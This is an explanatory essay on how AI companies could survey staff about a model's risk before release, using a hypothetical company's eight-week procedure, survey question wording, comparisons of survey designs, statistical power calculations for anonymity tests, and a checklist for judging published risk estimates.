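Suppose, using invented numbers, that readers think there is a 70% chance that a company's "very low" rating is right, and that a reviewer would endorse a correct rating 95% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. An endorsement would then raise the readers' confidence to about 92%. If the reviewer depends on the company and would endorse a wrong rating 60% of the time, an endorsement would raise the readers' confidence only to about 79%.

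METR's record gives some reason to think it is closer to the more independent reviewer. It publicly called Anthropic's February evidence on automated research inadequate while the company still had a veto. A reviewer mainly worried about losing access could have left that criticism out. But criticizing the evidence for a rating harms a company less than rejecting the rating, and these three reviews don't show whether METR would reject one.

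Reviewers also become more predictable over time. Anthropic now has METR's list of assumptions, its grading scale and its published objections. It can use these to fix real problems, for instance by adding an answer option below 1% to the staff survey, but it can also learn which arguments METR tends to accept and write its reports with those in mind. Changing reviewers would help, but Anthropic notes that no well-established organizations do this kind of work, so a company may have few to choose from.

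Endorsements from two reviewers aren't necessarily independent either. In all three cases, Anthropic gave METR an internal review or a draft of one while METR was still working on its own review. METR had good reason to want it, since internal reviewers may know about problems that outsiders would miss. But METR could first write down its own rating and main objections, then read the internal review and publish any changes it made as a result.

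## Putting a procedure together and testing whether it works

Suppose an AI company called Fernhill has 300 technical staff and plans to release a new model on March 1, 2027. It starts work on the model's risk rating on January 4, eight weeks earlier. The best time to ask staff for a first estimate was before Fernhill set the release date, but most of them have still barely used the model and few have taken a position on it.

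### Eight weeks at Fernhill

Fernhill surveys all 300 people. A smaller sample would save time, but the choice of whom to include could decide the result. An outside research group collects and keeps the answers, and staff get written permission to discuss the model with that group.

The group has to start in the first week because careful reviews take a long time. METR received Anthropic's supporting material for the February risk report on March 6. It sent a draft list of disagreements 19 days later and delivered its finished reviews on April 27, more than seven weeks after it began.

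| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Week 1 | Leaders stop commenting on the model's risk. Fernhill tells staff who will see their answers. The group tries out the questions on ten former employees. |
| Week 2 | Everyone spends at least five hours using the model, then answers the survey for the first time. |
| Weeks 3–5 | Staff write signed notes on what they have seen the model do, and colleagues question them about the notes. |
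| Week 6 | Staff answer again, before anyone circulates a draft rating. The group locks the answers and sends the board a code that would reveal later changes. |
| Week 7 | The group follows up with everyone, then sends the results to the leaders and the board at the same time. |
| Week 8 | The leaders and the board decide whether to release the model. Fernhill publishes the rating and the survey results. |
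| June | Staff answer once more, three months after the release. |

Each person writes the number of a randomly drawn card on every form instead of signing it. Staff answer on their own phones because an employer can monitor a work laptop.

AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, gives similar advice for its anonymous survey on obstacles to raising concerns. The survey is open to staff at six large AI developers. To check that respondents work there without asking for their names, AIWI includes trivial questions that only insiders could answer and monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. On the same web page, it promises "no metadata collection". AIWI may mean only metadata that could identify someone, but a nervous employee could easily notice the contradiction and stop. Fernhill avoids the problem by handing out its cards in person.

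In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) reports that it messaged 207 employees directly about a survey on their use of Claude, and 31% responded. At that rate Fernhill would get 93 answers. It aims for 240, so it sets aside half an hour of working time for each round.

### The three questions

Fernhill asks about the model's current risk, a capability threshold and the long-term risk from AI separately:

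1. "If we release this model with the safeguards on the attached page, what is the probability that within 12 months it contributes to an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and that would not have happened without it?"
2. "If we spent three months improving the model's tools without changing the model itself, what is the probability that it could then do the whole job of a newly hired junior researcher on most of our research teams, with no more supervision than the new hire would need?"
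3. "What is the probability that before 2100, AI from any developer, including systems nobody has built yet, kills all humans or permanently takes away humanity's control over its future?"

Fernhill doesn't use the answers to question 3 in its rating. It includes the question so that people worried about future AI can say so there instead of raising their answer to question 1.

Small differences in wording can change people's estimates a great deal. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers that Nolan cites, the typical answer was 5% for AI causing extinction or something similarly bad, but 10% when the question specified that humans would lose control of the AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely.

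People can type any number, either as a percentage or in the form "1 in 1,000", because a menu of answers could steer them. The software then shows the estimate in the other format and asks them to confirm it, since a misplaced decimal point changes an estimate tenfold. Instead of giving a number, people can choose "I don't know enough to answer" or "I would rather not say".

Before giving a number, respondents write down reasons for and against a high estimate. They also record what kind of access they had to the model and for roughly how long, as METR recommended after reviewing Anthropic's survey.

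Fernhill can compare the answers to question 2 with a test result, as long as it decides beforehand what score would count against those answers. Anthropic has set such a threshold for CoBench, an internal test. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to diagnose a problem that engineers solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%. On what appears to be the same test, its unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, according to Mowshowitz, and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. If Fernhill's model scored 90% on a test like this and staff still gave question 2 a median of 2%, the company would need to find out why.

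### Following up and publishing the spread

In week 7 the outside group sends all respondents the same message, correcting misunderstandings that showed up in the written reasons (for example, some people answered question 2 only for their own specialty) and asking everyone to answer again, even if their number hasn't changed. The group also picks 20 card numbers at random, ten from people who answered 1% or more to question 1 and ten from people who answered lower. It posts all 20 card numbers and invites those people to call without giving their names.

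Suppose 240 people answer question 1 as follows:

| Probability | Before follow-up | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | 96 | 99 |
| 0.01% to just under 0.1% | 70 | 71 |
| 0.1% to just under 1% | 43 | 42 |
| 1% to 10% | 25 | 21 |
| Above 10% | 6 | 7 |

The number of people whose risk estimate is 1% or more falls from 31 to 28, because nine people's estimates drop below 1% and six others' rise to at least 1%. If the group had contacted only the original 31, it would have counted 22 and missed the six whose estimates rose.

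That difference matters because of a rule Fernhill set in January. If at least 10% of respondents (24 people here) answer 1% or more to question 1, Fernhill's leaders must reply to their reasons in writing, and a committee of the board must accept the reply before the release. The one-sided follow-up would have kept the count below 24. The rule doesn't block a release automatically, because an automatic block would tempt some people to exaggerate the risk and others to understate it.

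Fernhill publishes the whole table and says that 60 people didn't answer. Depending on what those 60 would have said, between 9% and 29% of the staff would put the risk at 1% or more. Readers can see that the median is below 0.1% and that a sizeable minority thinks the risk is at least ten times higher.

The group also summarizes the reasons the 28 gave, removes details that could identify them, and lets them correct the draft using their card numbers. Fernhill prints the summary next to its reply. The Next Web reports that senior people at Anthropic argued for and against raising a rating in August, but readers can't tell how many were on each side or why. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report was more informative because the company published both critical reviews with it.

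### Choosing between five designs

Fernhill's procedure combines an anonymous survey with an outside collector, and other companies may need a different one. No single study appears to have compared all five designs below, so the entries are rough judgments.

| Design | Candor | Expertise used | Ability to follow up | Cost | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named interviews | Low if managers see the notes | High | Very good | High per person | A few people repeat the company's view |
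| Confidential survey | Medium, depending on trust | High if experts' answers get more weight | Good | Low | Staff expect someone to reveal their names |
| Anonymous survey | Fairly high | Limited, since novices and experts may count equally | Only by asking everyone again | Low | Nobody can question a careless or tactical answer |
| Scored tournament | High if the reward outweighs the social penalty | High among regular participants | Good, even under pseudonyms | High | The questions with clear answers aren't the important ones |
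| Survey run by an outsider | High if staff trust the outsider | Medium, since outsiders know less about the work | Good, through the outsider | Medium to high | The outsider depends on the company's goodwill |

Named interviews are best for discovering problems that nobody has thought to ask about and for working out what happened in a particular case. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, METR interviewed one Anthropic researcher when it assessed the model, and the researcher's impressions of the model's weaknesses were consistent with METR's own tests. One person can provide a useful observation like that, but can't show how widely colleagues share a worry.

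A confidential survey works best when only a dozen or so people understand the danger and they trust whoever keeps the record of who gave which answer. The company can then ask anyone who gave a surprising answer what they meant, which is more useful than a precise percentage from so few people.

An anonymous survey is better for a large staff with reason to fear their managers, especially if the company can't hire an outsider in time. A tournament suits a company that has at least six months and a few dozen questions with clear results, so it wouldn't help with Fernhill's March release. Fernhill could still use one over several releases to learn whose forecasts deserve attention.

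A company should bring in an outsider when it plans to publish the results, or when its staff have stopped believing its promises. An outsider costs more, and the extra cost is easiest to justify when regulators and customers will rely on the rating.

### A randomized test of names

Fernhill can't tell from one survey whether its precautions made anyone more candid. Tetlock and Mellers argue that organizations should introduce new accountability systems through carefully controlled field trials, to make sure the good effects outweigh the bad. The simplest trial would compare named and anonymous answers:

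1. The outside group randomly divides the staff into two halves.
2. One half gets an unsigned form. The other half gets the same form with a line for a name, and a truthful statement that the company's risk team will see it.
3. Everyone answers on the same morning, before they have had much time to compare forms.
4. The group compares the share of people in each half who give a high estimate, which it has defined beforehand as 1% or more on question 1.

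Random assignment makes the two halves similar on average in experience, seniority and concern about AI, so a difference too large to be chance would show that names changed the answers. Fernhill should run the test in week 2, because the company doesn't base its rating on that round. A test in June would do even less harm, but it could miss the distortion because people would no longer be under pressure from a launch.

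Suppose 20% of staff give a high estimate when they sign and 30% do when they don't. The number of respondents needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7]/(0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290.

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% if names make no difference, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). The terms in square brackets measure how much the answers vary by chance.

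The test therefore needs about 580 answers, but Fernhill has 300 technical staff. Even if all of them answered, the test would have a 52% chance of detecting the difference. With 240 answers, the chance would be about 44%. To have an 80% chance with 240 answers, attaching names to answers would have to reduce the share of high estimates from about 36% to 20%.

A small test that finds no difference would also be easy to misread. If 20% of people in both halves of a 240-person test gave a high estimate, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −10 to +10 percentage points. Fernhill could not rule out that a third of the people who would give a high estimate anonymously would give a lower one under their names.

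Several companies would have to pool their results. Three companies of Fernhill's size, each with an 80% response rate, would supply 720 answers, enough for about 88% power. At the 31% response rate Anthropic got from its direct messages, it would take seven such companies. Each should divide its own staff at random, so that a difference between companies can't be mistaken for an effect of anonymity.

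Pooling seems feasible, since four large developers took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report. The test only requires the difference pooled across companies, so the organizer could promise not to compare or rank them, as AIWI does for its survey. This could reassure companies that worry about looking worse than their competitors, and it would give staff less reason to protect their employer's reputation.

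The organizer also has to count the people who don't answer. Suppose 30 of every 100 people hold a high estimate, and 15 of them skip the form when it asks for a name. Of the 85 who answer, 15 (about 18%) report a high estimate, even though nobody misreports anything. The organizer should publish the response rate for each half and calculate the share of high estimates among everyone who received a form.

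Higher estimates on unsigned forms wouldn't necessarily be more accurate, since anonymity may only make people more willing to raise the alarm. Both forms could include ten forecasting questions whose results are due within six months. Comparing the two groups' accuracy on those questions would indirectly check whether the staff with unsigned forms also judge better.

The test also can't reveal a mistake that both halves share. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff overestimated their productivity when they reported a roughly fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview. If they believed the figure, answering anonymously would not have changed it.

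### Cheaper checks

Fernhill can learn something about pressure on its staff by asking the same people twice. They first answer on a signed form. A week later they answer on an unsigned one and tick a box to show whether their signed answer was lower, the same or higher, so nobody has to match the two forms.

If 10% of people had lowered their signed answer and nobody had raised theirs, about 80 respondents would be enough for 80% power. This is far fewer than 580 because each person serves as their own comparison. Some people will raise their signed answer by chance, so Fernhill would need more than 80. Some will also repeat their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide part of the effect.

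Another check compares answers by seniority and by how much company stock people own. A gap on one form proves little, because senior staff may know more and people who expect the company to do well may keep more of its stock. It is more informative if the gap differs between the signed and unsigned forms. If 30% of senior staff give a high estimate on both forms, while junior staff go from 15% on the signed form to 30% on the unsigned one, junior staff were probably holding back when they signed. But with 60 people in each group, chance alone typically shifts a gap by about 8 percentage points, so Fernhill could detect only large changes.

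Fernhill can also have the outside group survey people within a month of their leaving. They would answer the original questions about the same model again, on an unsigned form marked with their old card number, and say whether their earlier answer was what they believed at the time. The group shouldn't wait much longer than that, because Anthropic warns that memory may have distorted its staff's answers about their work a year earlier.

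If 10% of Fernhill's technical staff leave each year and half of them respond, the group will get only 15 answers. Some will come from people who left because they were worried, and others from people who still own shares. The group should therefore compare each person's new answer with their own earlier one, rather than with the answers of people who stayed. Fifteen answers are too few to give a reliable percentage, but if six people say they lowered their estimates to avoid trouble, that is enough to show Fernhill has a problem.

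### Judging a published estimate from outside

A reader who has only the published report can still check six things:

1. Whom did the company ask? Look for the number of people, how the company chose them and how much they had used the model. Anthropic's account of its 2025 survey is a good example. It explains how the company found its 132 respondents, admits that people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer, and warns that they may have exaggerated Claude's benefits because the survey wasn't anonymous.
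2. How many people answered, out of how many? When Anthropic described its April survey about Claude Mythos Preview, it gave the number of participants, eighteen, but not how many people it had invited.
3. What exactly was the question, and what was the lowest possible answer? If the lowest option was "below 50%", even a unanimous result can't support a rating of "very low".
4. What were the answers before and after any follow-up? Check whether the company contacted everyone or only the people with alarming answers, and whether it counted missing answers as reassuring ones. METR found this second mistake in the February report.
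5. Who could block or edit the findings? An outside review is more convincing if the company could redact only sensitive details and the reviewer could disclose every redaction. If there was no outside review, find out who could have requested one.
6. What did the company revise? Compare the final version with earlier drafts if they are public, and check whether the wording of a threshold has changed since the last report. Look also for objections that the company accepted without changing its conclusion, which Mowshowitz thinks happened at several points in Anthropic's August report.
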